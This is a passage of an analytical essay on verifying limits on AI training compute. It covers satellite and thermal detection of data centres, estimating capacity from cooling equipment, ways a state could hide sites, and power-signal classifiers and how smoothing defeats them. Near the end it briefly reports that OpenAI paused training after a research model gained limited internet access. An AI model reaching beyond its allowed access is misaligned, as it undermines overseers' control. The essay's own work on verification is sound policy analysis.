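A new site drawing 400 MW needs a major grid connection or its own power station, and a lot of cooling equipment. A site drawing 0.4 MW could fit in part of an ordinary office building, and its heat would be hard to distinguish from a supermarket's. The cost falls in the same proportion. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, the run of 10^27 FLOP costs about $1.4 billion and the run of 10^24 FLOP costs $1.4 million. The smaller sum is about 0.014 per cent of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in one quarter.

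Scher and colleagues propose locating the world's AI chips, gathering them into monitored facilities and giving inspectors continuing physical access. Power monitoring is only one of several ways they suggest of finding the chips. They do not expect satellites to find a run of 10^24 FLOP. A treaty with a threshold that low depends on consent, however good remote sensors become.

Frontier runs are much larger than that, though nobody outside the companies knows exactly how large. In July 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, which xAI had released a year earlier, as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. It also found that the compute behind frontier language models had grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest run of mid-2026 would have used about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP. Either growth slowed or somebody passed that level without saying so. Outsiders could not tell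 which, even though these were commercial runs that nobody was trying to hide from a treaty inspector.

Huang's figure for GPT-6 Astra gives a rough idea of how much computation frontier training runs may use. If 100,000 Blackwell chips ran for 100 days at 40 per cent of their rated speed, they would perform about 9 × 10^26 operations. The number of chips comes from Huang, but the length of the run is a guess.

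Anthropic's runs seem to have been smaller. The pseudonymous backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, quotes the company's December disclosure that most of its frontier models used no more than 10^26 FLOP, and often considerably less, including post-training. Vladimir Nesov replied that the claim covers only most of the Claude models released in 2026, so the largest may have used more. Even so, most of that year's Claude models would not cross California's threshold, which backslashN calls "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying compute.

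A run of 10^26 FLOP would still need about 40 MW on H100s, which would be noticeable in a building of its own, but the run would probably share one with other work. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculates that the largest site of December 2025 could complete over 20 runs the size of GPT-4's every month. GPT-4's training used roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so that site could perform about 4 × 10^26 operations a month. A forbidden run of 10^26 FLOP would take up about a quarter of one month's capacity, and the site's electricity bill might be no different from the previous month's.

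Large sites are also becoming more common. Bogaart and colleagues report that the AI computing capacity added each quarter is doubling every nine months. A 400 MW site stands out today, but in a few years there will be many more sites that size, most of them presumably used for permitted work.

### During the run and afterwards

An atomic explosion is over in an instant, but its debris drifts for weeks. A training run gives off heat throughout the weeks or months it lasts, so a verifier has many chances to look. A developer can lower a run's power demand by stretching it out, but only up to a practical limit. Epoch AI calculates that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, because a developer who started later could use better chips and methods and finish sooner. A state determined to hide a run might accept that inefficiency, but it too would risk ending up with an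 outdated model.

Once the chips stop, their heat soon disappears and leaves nothing to collect outside the building. Electricity records and satellite images from the weeks of training may survive, but only if somebody was already making them. A verifier therefore needs to start recording before it has any particular suspicion.

The trained model remains inside the data centre as a file. A model with 350 billion parameters takes up about 700 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and fits on a pocket-sized drive. A state can copy the finished model within hours and use it wherever it has suitable chips, whereas a state that has tested a bomb still needs scarce plutonium for each additional one. If a verifier discovers the training run a month late, closing the data centre will not deprive the state of the model.

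The finished model is also the nearest equivalent to debris. When developers do not publish enough information, Epoch AI estimates a language model's training compute from its scores on standard tests, much as chemists in 1949 worked backwards from fragments of the bomb. But barium-140 decays at a fixed rate, while the compute needed for a given score keeps falling. Epoch AI thinks, for example, that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. The method also works only if outsiders can test the model, and a government that had broken a treaty could keep its model on its own machines and prevent foreigners from using it.

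## Finding data centres and estimating their size from outside

A site big enough for a large training run has a lot of power and cooling equipment outdoors. Analysts can see that equipment in satellite images, much as analysts in 1956 saw the nuclear complex near Dodonovo in a balloon photograph. Epoch AI already uses satellite images to find AI data centres and estimate their computing capacity. Most owners are not hiding these sites, so Epoch AI's results are a better guide to open sites than to ones a government wants to conceal.

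### Finding and confirming a site

The search for a data centre usually starts with a written source. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists company announcements, news reports, other databases and social media posts among its leads. When the New York Times reported that Amazon had data centres in Mississippi, the researchers knew the county but not the address. They searched satellite images of the county and found a large patch of freshly cleared land. The buildings on it matched an Amazon data centre they had already identified in Indiana.

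Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites are good enough for this first look. Each pixel covers about ten metres, so the images show cleared land and new roofs but not cooling fans. For a closer view, analysts buy existing images from commercial operators or order new ones. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* puts the price at between about $15 and several hundred dollars per square kilometre.

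Official records also help, at least in the United States, where data centres normally need an air-quality permit because their backup generators burn diesel. The permit application may include blueprints and the number of planned buildings, but it may not name the real owner. Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* describes companies using holding companies to hide their identity for as long as they can, as Meta did with one called Wildcat LLC.

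Epoch AI then looks for three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory. Rectangular cooling units with fans on top are placed around the building or on its roof. There is a row of backup generators beside it, and a nearby substation connects it to the grid. A building of similar size with only lorries and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse. These features vary by country. In China and the United Arab Emirates, for example, the substation is often indoors.

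Pictures taken during construction can show things that the roof later covers. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that the foundations may reveal how many rows of racks the building will hold. Analysts can also use such pictures to check what companies announce. On 21 April 2025 the developer Khazna reported that the steel structures of its data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. But an image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and the steelwork was only nearing completion in August.

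An infrared camera can show whether the finished equipment is warm. In December 2025 SatVu (2025), a British company, released a 3.5-metre-resolution thermal image of a large data centre in Rockdale, Texas. It shows the cooling systems and substations at work, but the site was a bitcoin mine, and an analyst could not have ruled out AI chips from the heat alone. Sharp thermal images from commercial satellites have also been scarce. Payload, a space-industry publication, reports that the camera on SatVu's first satellite failed, and the company did not launch its second until March 2026.

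### From fans to chips in Omaha

To estimate a site's size, Epoch AI counts the cooling units and works out how much heat each can remove. It bases this on the type of unit, the number and width of its fans and the floor space it takes up, using a statistical model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of products. Two formulas then turn cooling into power:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

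total power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is the power that the computing equipment can draw. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lights and power supplies. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of the whole site's power to its IT power. Epoch AI normally assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for companies like Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for others.

One building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. In an image with 30-centimetre pixels, each fan is about 18 pixels wide, so an analyst can count and measure them. On film from a Genetrix camera 25 kilometres away, each fan would have been a dot about 0.03 millimetres wide, probably too small to count.

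Epoch AI's model gives the seven towers a combined capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit document provides a check, because it states that 144,480 gallons of water a minute can flow through them. By industry convention, every three gallons a minute corresponds to 4.396 kilowatts of cooling:

144,480 ÷ 3 × 4.396 kW ≈ 212 MW

The two figures agree to within 1 per cent. That is unusually good.

The cooling overhead must be between 1 and the peak PUE of 1.2, so the building's IT power is between 175 and 210 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts the whole site at 237 megawatts, so other buildings presumably account for the rest.

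The next step is to work out how many chips that power could support:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × 1.74)

The factor of 1.74 covers the rest of the server and the networking equipment. Nobody can see the chips from outside, so Epoch AI infers their type from what the owner had available when the building opened. For Omaha it assumes a mix of four kinds of TPU, Google's own AI chip, and estimates that they have the computing power of 199,000 H100s, or about 840 H100-equivalents per megawatt.

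Epoch AI believes that its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 per cent of the time. For Omaha, that gives a range of 169 to 332 megawatts, or 142,000 to 279,000 H100-equivalents if the guess about the chips is right.

A verifier who did not know who made the chips would be much less certain of the site's computing capacity. If the site held Nvidia's Blackwell chips, rated at about 1.2 kilowatts each, 237 megawatts would support about 114,000 of them, equal to roughly 284,000 H100s. With the mix of chips in Huawei's largest known site, the same power would support only about 113,000 H100-equivalents. Including the error in the power estimate widens the range to between about 80,000 and 400,000 H100-equivalents. At the speeds assumed in the worked example, a training run of 10^27 FLOP would take about a year at the bottom of that range and about ten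 weeks at the top.

A data centre's computing capacity can also change without any change outdoors, because a company can replace old chips with better ones. Epoch AI expects the Omaha site to have about 1.7 times as much power by the third quarter of 2028 but 4.5 times as much computing capacity.

### How good the estimates are

Epoch AI's estimates of cooling capacity were almost exactly right at the two sites where it has obtained the true figure. Where it had only another figure for comparison, such as an estimate based on the number of chips, its estimates were between 77 and 118 per cent of that figure. But the researchers had adjusted the model using the same comparisons, so its error at a new site is probably larger. Judging by the product specifications, a cooling unit's true capacity could be anywhere from half to double the model's figure, depending on how the operator runs it.

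For OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, six sources give between 139 and 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147. The range is wider for xAI's Colossus in Memphis, where the Federation of American Scientists reports estimates from about 200 to 500 megawatts. The published figure is 300. If a treaty required states to register sites above 300 megawatts, estimates this far apart could not show whether Colossus had to be registered.

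The biggest errors come from misreading the equipment. Epoch AI once calculated that a Microsoft building in Wisconsin could use 1.5 gigawatts, which was implausible for its size, because the researchers had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Amazon's standard buildings are easy to underestimate because they have no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

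Trackers also disagree, even about sites that their owners have announced. According to Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026*, Epoch AI lists Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, as the first to reach one gigawatt, while the research firm SemiAnalysis ranks it fourth.

### What Epoch AI has found, including in China

By September 2026, Epoch AI's database covered 86 sites and an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity (Epoch AI, *AI data centers*). On 3 December the estimate was 46 per cent, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports an earlier count, in which Epoch AI had located 15 per cent of the world's frontier AI chips.

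Epoch AI may have found anywhere from less than a third to more than three-quarters of the world's AI computing capacity. Much of the rest is probably not hidden, since the database consists mostly of American sites, gives priority to large ones and leaves out most of those that opened before 2024. Epoch AI acknowledges that it may also be missing many sites below 100 megawatts. A verifier checking a register of data centres would have to account for all the missing sites, and keep doing so, because the computing capacity of the world's largest site has been doubling every seven months.

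Estimating a data centre's size from outside would also require deciding what counts as one site. Epoch AI's *Data Centers* groups buildings that share an owner or operator and are usually less than 10 kilometres apart, whether or not a network connects them. A treaty might instead define a cluster by its network, but photographs do not show underground cables.

The best-studied Chinese example is Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates its IT power at 170 megawatts and its computing capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest site in the world. Horinger has little more than half as much computing capacity per megawatt as Omaha, because Huawei's chips are less energy-efficient.

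Epoch AI could use regulatory filings for Omaha, but for Horinger it lists company disclosures, the kind of evidence that turned out to be wrong at Ajman. According to one report, the campus could grow to 50 buildings, but Epoch AI has not been able to confirm this. Satellite images should show whether that is happening once builders start clearing the land.

### Searching without a tip

A verifier looking for an undeclared data centre may have no press report to start from, and the Federation of American Scientists judges satellite images poorly suited to finding one from scratch. Even a very large data centre may be hard to tell from other industrial buildings, and the Federation describes automated searching as mostly conceptual so far. It also mentions a 2024 argument by Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz that satellite images reveal little about the number or type of chips.

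Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic about large sites. They rely on a program that the researcher Joshua Clymer built in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite images. It detected every site in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. This appears to be the only measured result of its kind, but Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that it comes from a single study of known sites.

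Recognising a known data centre is easier than searching a country for unknown ones. If a program checked a million large buildings and wrongly flagged one in a thousand as a data centre, it would produce a thousand false alarms. It would also have to tell which of the real data centres are used for AI, since most are not. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that uses other than AI accounted for over 80 per cent of data centres' electricity use in 2024. They expect that a state could fairly easily hide any differences in how AI chips are cooled.

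Cooling becomes less distinctive as sites get smaller, as Koopmanschap and Barten's figures show:

| Computing capacity | Power | Cooling visible outside | Data centres worldwide with at least this much power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 H100-equivalents | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | Somewhere between the other two rows |
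| 100 H100-equivalents | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 10,000 to 30,000 |

The largest of these stands out because it needs a cooling tower, even though its chips fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. Only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have one. The smallest fits in a shipping container and needs air-conditioning units like those that 43 per cent of commercial buildings have.

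Whether a 10-megawatt detection limit is good enough depends on the treaty. Ten thousand H100s would need about 290 days to perform 10^26 operations, so a verifier who could find every site that size would have a fair chance of catching a run above that threshold at a single site. The same chips would pass the draft superintelligence treaty's threshold of 10^24 in three days, and a site a tenth as large, which the program would probably miss, would pass it in a month.

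### Sites built to be hidden

Nobody seems to have measured the chance of finding a data centre that a government is trying to hide. Published estimates rely on calculation and expert judgment. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that a verifier could not rule out hidden sites of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the larger ones would be hard to hide. Scher and Thiergart think a state could probably hide a site of 5,000 chips, which would draw about 6 megawatts.

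Chip sales put a rough upper limit on how many chips could be hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that investigators could trace all but about a million of the rest. A million H100s could still complete a training run of 10^27 FLOP in about a month.

The simplest disguise for a data centre is probably an ordinary factory. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, by Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), points out that chips can arrive there in normal deliveries and staff can come and go without raising questions. A substation and cooling equipment would also be normal at a heavy industrial plant.

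A state could also build in a mine, with its own power supply, and pass off the construction as mining. The heat would still have to go somewhere. Wasil and colleagues consider infrared images particularly promising for concealed sites because heat is hard to mask, but water can absorb a great deal of it. Warming a cubic metre of water by one degree takes about 4.2 megajoules, so 150 megawatts of heat would warm a river carrying 100 cubic metres a second by

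150 ÷ (4.2 × 100) ≈ 0.36°C

An infrared satellite could easily miss a change that small, although it might detect a warmer patch near the outlet.

A data centre could also be hidden on a military base. Satellites can photograph the base, but fences, guards and private power supplies are normal there, and the government has a ready excuse for refusing visitors. Scher and Thiergart note that the US Navy has at least 100 reactors, each producing tens of megawatts of electricity or more. They recommend keeping AI data centres out of sensitive military facilities because verification would be much harder there.

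Researchers have studied the sea floor in more detail than the other hiding places. Microsoft ran 864 servers in a steel capsule off Orkney for two years, using 240 kilowatts. Teague and colleagues ask whether a state could hide something almost a thousand times as powerful, with 100,000 H100-equivalents drawing 150 to 200 megawatts. To find out whether an infrared satellite would notice, they estimate how much the sea would warm:

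warming = heat ÷ (heat capacity of water × current speed × width of site × depth of mixing)

A site 100 metres wide that releases 200 megawatts of heat would warm the water by about 0.3°C, assuming the heat mixes to a depth of 10 metres and the current flows at 0.17 metres a second. That is within the sea's natural variation, and coastal currents are usually faster, which would reduce the warming. A satellite would therefore be unlikely to detect the site unless the water was shallow or calm.

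An underwater data centre would also be difficult to detect by sound. The US Navy's underwater microphones use the kind of deep-ocean sound channel that inspired Mogul, and can detect less than a watt of sound from several hundred kilometres away. But a data centre in 35 metres of coastal water would put little sound into that channel. Teague and colleagues estimate that a microphone would have to be within 5 to 20 kilometres of the data centre, usually inside the monitored state's territorial waters. It would pick up a hum at 100 or 120 cycles per second, which could also come from a wind farm or a ship's generator.

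They think a verifier would have a better chance of spotting the construction work. Only about 60 ships worldwide lay submarine cables, perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the power cables such a site would need, and their transponders make them easy to follow. Maintenance could reveal the site later. When Meta trained a model on 16,384 H100s in 2024, the run was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days. At the same rate, 100,000 chips would have about two interruptions an hour. Software could deal with many of these, but some would need a technician.

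Teague and colleagues conclude that underwater sites are less likely than underground or disguised ones. That ranking is a judgment, and their temperatures and listening distances are rough calculations that nobody has tested on a site of this size. The ranking is still convincing, because underwater sites cost more and involve ships. A verifier with a limited budget should spend more on factories and mines than on the sea.

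### Compared with the balloons

Satellites do better than Genetrix on all four points that matter most to a verifier:

| | Genetrix, 1956 | Imaging satellites, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | About 9 per cent of the Soviet Union and China | Almost all land in coarse images, and chosen places in sharp ones |
| Ability to revisit | Only by luck | Every few days, or on request |
| Delay before pictures arrive | About 10 to 13 days after launch, if all went well | Usually hours or days |
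| Chance of being stopped | High, with photographs from only 40 of 516 balloons | Very low in peacetime, apart from cloud |

Imaging all of China once would cost about $144 million at the lowest commercial price, which a large government could afford even if it had no satellites of its own. Satellites may also begin to revisit sites much more often. DataCentreNews UK reports that SatVu's planned constellation could return to a site up to 20 times a day.

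One advantage of the balloons over satellites was that nobody could predict exactly where they would go. Satellite orbits are predictable. Before its nuclear tests in May 1998, India worked largely at night and put equipment back in place before American satellites passed over, and the United States failed to foresee the tests. A verifier that buys satellite images can also lose access to them. In March 2025 the US government temporarily cut off Ukraine's access to commercial images it had been supplying.

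Aerial and satellite images work best for checking rules about outdoor equipment. In April 2025, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's Colossus site, although the company had permission for only 15, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Residents complained, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and an image from October showed 12. The April photographs were taken from an aeroplane, but satellite images could also have shown how many turbines there were.

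A limit on training is harder to check because the same equipment can be idle, in use for permitted work or in use for training that breaks the treaty. In Vineland, New Jersey, a 50-megawatt data centre had reportedly started up in October 2025, and all its rooftop cooling was in place by March 2026. But thermal images from a drone showed that it was not operating, according to SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures*. An estimate based only on the cooling units would have wrongly counted thousands of chips as working.

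## Telling a forbidden training run from permitted computing

Even if the roof at Vineland had been warm, the thermal images could not have shown what the chips were computing. To enforce a cap on training compute, a verifier has to find out whether a busy site is training a model and, if so, whether the run exceeds the cap, and evidence collected from outside is weak on both points.

### One building, many uses

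AI chips can run many scientific simulations as well as training and inference. An operator can switch them between these jobs by loading different software, without changing anything outside the building. Measuring electricity use does little to distinguish training from inference, because the two need similar amounts of power, according to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review of the strain that data centres put on power networks.

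Reinforcement learning blurs the line further, because the model has to write attempts at a task before it can learn from them, and the writing is inference. Suppose the model learns from one attempt in four. At two operations per parameter for each token it writes, the writing takes 4 × 2 = 8 operations for every 6 spent on learning. Chips also tend to write less efficiently than they train, because they spend much of the time fetching data from memory. If they reach 10 per cent of their rated speed while writing and 40 per cent while learning, the share of chip time spent on writing is

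(8 ÷ 0.1) ÷ (8 ÷ 0.1 + 6 ÷ 0.4) = 80 ÷ 95 ≈ 84 per cent

A training run can therefore consist mostly of inference, though these numbers are only illustrative. A developer could even generate the text at one site and train on it at another. The first site would look like one that serves customers, because the two would differ only in what the developer does with the text afterwards.

Even when a site is clearly training a model, the training may be legal. Under a cap of 10^27 FLOP, the 400-megawatt site in the worked example could lawfully train one model for 100 days and would break the rule on day 101, although the computation that day would be the same as the day before. If the developer claimed to have finished one model on day 60 and started another, an outsider would have no way to check.

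### A rhythm in the power supply

The best candidate for a trace of the computation that could be detected remotely is a rhythm in the site's electricity use. In pretraining, each chip uses its share of a batch of text to calculate corrections to the model's parameters. Then all the chips exchange their corrections and add them up, because they need to start the next batch with the same parameters. A chip draws close to full power while it calculates and much less while it exchanges data. Thousands of chips do this in step, so the whole site's demand rises and falls.

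In *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*, Choukse, Warrier and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA treat this rhythm as a danger to the grid. Their readings come from inside a data centre, from racks of H100s in a large training job. Most of the fluctuation was between 0.2 and 3 cycles a second. They write that a single data centre's demand can swing by tens of megawatts in extreme cases. Long transmission lines and neighbouring generators have natural frequencies in the same range, so a data centre's fluctuations could amplify oscillations in them. At higher frequencies, the fluctuations could damage the shafts of power-station turbines.

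Inference has no such rhythm when the chips answer requests that arrive at different times, because their ups and downs mostly cancel out. If n chips each vary by p watts, the site's demand varies by roughly

n × p if they are in step, and √n × p if they are not

If 100,000 chips each vary by 500 watts, their total power draw varies by 50 megawatts when they move in step and by about 0.16 megawatts when they move independently. Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) reports that training creates repeated, site-wide fluctuations and inference does not.

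### What a power company saw in Virginia

Engineers have detected a rhythm like this from outside a data centre. In July 2025 the power flow on a transmission line in the territory of Dominion Energy, a Virginia power company, began to swing by 10 to 15 megawatts after a nearby line went out of service. At first this looked like grid instability. Mishra, Pudasaini and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning Real-World Data Center Load Behavior*, traced the swings to one of the two connections supplying a 100-megawatt data centre, where demand rose and fell every two and a half seconds. Demand had been swinging this way before the outage, but people noticed only when the outage pushed the power onto a single line.

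They then went through about a year of records. In the summer of 2024 the data centre's demand had fluctuated at 0.7 cycles a second, which never happened again. The most common rhythm after that was 0.2 cycles a second, and the 0.4 that had caused the alarm appeared only after nearly a year. Mishra and colleagues do not identify the computation behind any of these rhythms. They think talking to data centre owners is useful but impractical for large numbers of sites. So a power company with excellent instruments detected the activity in its own territory but did not identify it, even though nobody was apparently trying to hide anything.

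A foreign government would find these power swings much harder to detect. Dominion's sensors were outside the data centre but inside the United States, in the company's own substations. In principle, a government could plug a recorder into a wall socket at its embassy and look for small ripples in the supply. But the swings in Virginia spread over several lines and transformers at the next large substation, and the nearest power plant showed no measurable response to them, so a recorder in a distant city would have little chance of detecting them.

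Ordinary electricity records would not contain the rhythm either. Averaging power over a time t shrinks a swing of frequency f at least by a factor of

π × f × t

Averaging over 15 minutes shrinks a swing at 0.4 cycles a second by a factor of about 1,100, so a 12-megawatt swing would appear as about 10 kilowatts. A spy who stole a year of these readings would learn how much power the site used but almost nothing about the rhythm of that use. The verifier needs data from faster instruments, such as those Dominion used. PNNL's *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations* (2026), from an American government laboratory, finds that grid sensors of this type record slow oscillations very well but have trouble with faster ones.

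### Classifiers and where their sensors were

Three studies from 2026 tried to identify training automatically. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used the counters that NVIDIA builds into its chips, which report power, temperature, memory use and similar quantities once a second. They trained a classifier on 1,404 runs of AI training, inference and other work, including physics simulations and cryptocurrency mining. Over five rounds, they disguised training in new ways and then improved the classifier. Their method depends on accurate readings, so it would need hardware that stops the chips' owner from sending the verifier false ones.

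The verifier can avoid that problem by using its own sensor. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single chip and took ten million readings a second. They found that training was easiest to recognise when the software adjusts the parameters. The chip briefly draws less power at that point, probably because it is waiting for its memory, and this drop does not occur in inference.

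Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, came closest to outside monitoring. They imagined a verifier's meter on the supply to a whole site and tested their method on simulated data. The main difficulty is that the rhythm drifts, because every chip has to wait for the slowest one and some slow down when they overheat or develop faults. They borrowed a technique from sonar for following a faint tone as its pitch changes. A computer cuts five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second frames, works out how strongly each frequency stands out in each frame, and looks for the path through the frames with the highest score:

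score = (S − J) ÷ n

S measures how far the path's frequency stands out from the rest on a logarithmic scale, summed over the n frames. J is the number of steps the path takes up or down in frequency. A real rhythm scores well because it stands out in every frame and its frequency changes slowly. Noise may stand out in one frame, but the path has to jump in frequency to find it in the next. One simulated example of inference scored 0.73, below the alarm level of about 0.91.

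The results depend heavily on where the sensor is and on whether the operator is hiding anything:

| Study | Position of the sensor | Data | Result without disguise | Result against the hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Inside the chip | Real, from nine kinds of chip | Caught 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work | Recognised 43% |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | On one chip's power cables | Real, from one chip | Sorted 97% of recordings correctly | Caught 48 to 88%, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
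| Kimpson and colleagues | On the site's power supply | Simulated | Caught at least 96% of five-minute samples, with 1% false alarms | Caught 27% of samples, but 87% of runs within a day |
| Mishra and colleagues | At substations outside the site | Real, from one data centre | Found a rhythm but did not identify the work | Not tested |

In 2024, Scher and Thiergart expected that it would be difficult to tell what chips were doing from their power use if a state was trying to hide it. Newer results are more encouraging, partly because disguising a training run slows it down or requires more computation. The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried slowed training by between 28 and 69 per cent. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, the only disguise that often worked was varying the amount of work in each cycle enormously. In a small real experiment, the most effective form of this disguise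 needed 93 per cent more computation to train an equally good model. At that rate, a 100-day run would take 193 days on the same chips. But the experiment used a model with 30 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than a frontier model, and the extra computation needed could be quite different at full scale.

None of the three classifiers works from abroad. Each needs a sensor on the site or on its supply cable, and the monitored state would have to allow it.

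Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that their method detects any regular cycle in roughly the right range, so a detection would not prove that a model was being trained. Chips may also run in step when a company tests a model on a long list of questions, or when a group of servers only reads users' prompts before other servers write the answers. Many large simulations also alternate between calculating and exchanging data. A permitted training run would be detected too, and the rhythm would not reveal how large the run was.

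The method could also miss reinforcement learning. Kimpson and colleagues still caught every run when they diluted training with other work to a fifth of the site's load. In the example above, learning takes up 16 per cent of the chip time, slightly less than the lowest share they tried. A run that alternates between minutes of writing and a short burst of learning would also have a slower cycle than the ones they searched for.

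### Batteries and busywork

Data-centre owners are now trying to remove the rhythm in their power demand for reasons unrelated to treaties. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla and Yogarathnam, 2026) reports that Southern Company, an American utility, limits power fluctuations between 0.1 and 5 cycles a second to 10 megawatts where a large site joins its grid. A 400-megawatt site whose demand dropped by 30 per cent in every cycle would produce a swing of 120 megawatts, and the owner would have to remove most of it.

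Choukse and colleagues compare three ways to keep power use steady. Software can give the chips unnecessary multiplications whenever their activity drops. The chips can keep their power at or above a set level, which used 10.5 per cent more energy in one simulation. Batteries in the racks can also charge during the pauses and discharge during the calculations, which wastes much less energy.

The batteries do not need to hold much energy. Suppose the site draws 400 megawatts for two-thirds of a second and 280 megawatts for the next third, for an average of 360. To keep the supply at that average, the batteries have to provide

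(400 − 360) MW × ⅔ s ≈ 27 megajoules ≈ 7.4 kilowatt-hours

That is about a tenth of what an electric car's battery holds. Delivering it quickly is harder, because the batteries have to switch between supplying 40 megawatts and absorbing 80 megawatts every second without wearing out. Slower cycles need more storage, about twenty times as much for a 20-second cycle.

Some of this equipment already works. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) reports that smoothing software completely removed the pulses caused by training. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes using similar software on real training jobs. *EasyRider* (2026) proposes a power supply for each rack that turns a sudden 80 per cent drop into a gradual change over tens of seconds.

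It is less clear how much smoothing would defeat a good detector. When Kimpson and colleagues removed half of the signal around the rhythm's frequency, their method did almost as well. When they removed 90 per cent or more near the middle of the range, it caught only 45 to 63 per cent of samples. Filling the pauses with extra work did not hide a single simulated run, which is hard to reconcile with the complete success reported from the real cluster. Someone would have to test the detector on a smoothed site to settle this. Kimpson and colleagues did not simulate a battery large enough to flatten the load entirely, but they accept that such a battery would erase the signal.

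A verifier could get around the battery by measuring power between it and the chips, but that would require another meter on the site. A ban on deliberate concealment, like the one in the ABM Treaty, wouldn't help much either, because a state could truthfully say that the batteries protect the grid and that the power company requires them.

### Fifty false alarms

Suppose a verifier somehow has a test that works from outside and applies it to 1,000 large sites, of which 5 are breaking the treaty. The test catches 90 per cent of breaches and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other sites. On average it gives 5 × 0.90 = 4.5 true flags and 995 × 0.05 ≈ 50 false ones. The chance that a flagged site is really in breach is

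4.5 ÷ (4.5 + 49.75) ≈ 8 per cent

About eleven out of twelve accusations would be wrong, even though the test classifies 95 per cent of sites correctly. Innocent sites far outnumber guilty ones, so even a small error rate produces many false accusations.

The verifier could not even tell from the total number of flags whether anyone was cheating. If all 1,000 sites were innocent, the test would still flag about 50 of them, give or take 7, so the 54 flags it gives with five violators would not stand out.

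With better tests, a larger share of flags would be correct. At the rates Rahman and Tajdari achieved with measurements from inside the chips, there would be about 5 true flags and 30 false ones, so one flag in seven would be right. The test by Kimpson and colleagues has a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent for each five minutes, which would produce almost 2,900 false alarms a day across 995 innocent sites. They therefore combine the samples and raise an alarm only when enough evidence has built up, which reduces false alarms to about one site in a thousand. The verifier would then have about four true flags and one false one.

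But combining samples removes only random errors. If an innocent site's nightly model tests resemble training, they will do so every night, and more readings will only make the verifier more confident in the wrong answer. The one-in-a-thousand rate also comes from simulated sites running simulated inference. Real data centres may have many more regular patterns of activity unrelated to training.

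A second test would help if its mistakes were unrelated to the first test's. If such a test had the same rates as the first and were applied only to the flagged sites, it would leave about 4 true flags and 2 or 3 false ones. But most of the evidence an outsider can collect is not independent. Heat, chip purchases and a large electricity bill all show that a site is big and busy, and the innocent sites are big and busy too.

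The Air Force's 111 false alarms before the first Soviet nuclear test look worse than any of this, but it could settle the matter by chemical analysis, without Soviet permission. For a data centre, a verifier would probably have to inspect the operator's records or the chips themselves to be sure, and the monitored state can refuse. Even if that state agreed to seven inspections a year, as the Americans wanted for underground explosions, a verifier choosing at random among the 54 flagged sites would have only about an even chance of visiting one in breach.

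### OpenAI's pause

OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. A rival government trying to check this without OpenAI's help might have been able to confirm very little, though this is an inference, not a reported finding.

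If OpenAI had left the chips idle, the government would have had a fair chance of noticing. Idle chips draw only 20 to 25 per cent of a site's full power, according to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids*, so the cooling equipment would have had much less heat to remove, and an infrared satellite might have detected the difference in clear weather. Grid readings alone would have been less reliable. Cheerla and Yogarathnam point out that when a site's demand falls, grid sensors don't always show whether the computers have less work or have moved to backup power. In July 2026, data centres in the eastern United States moved about 3,800 megawatts of demand to backup supplies after a single power line fault.

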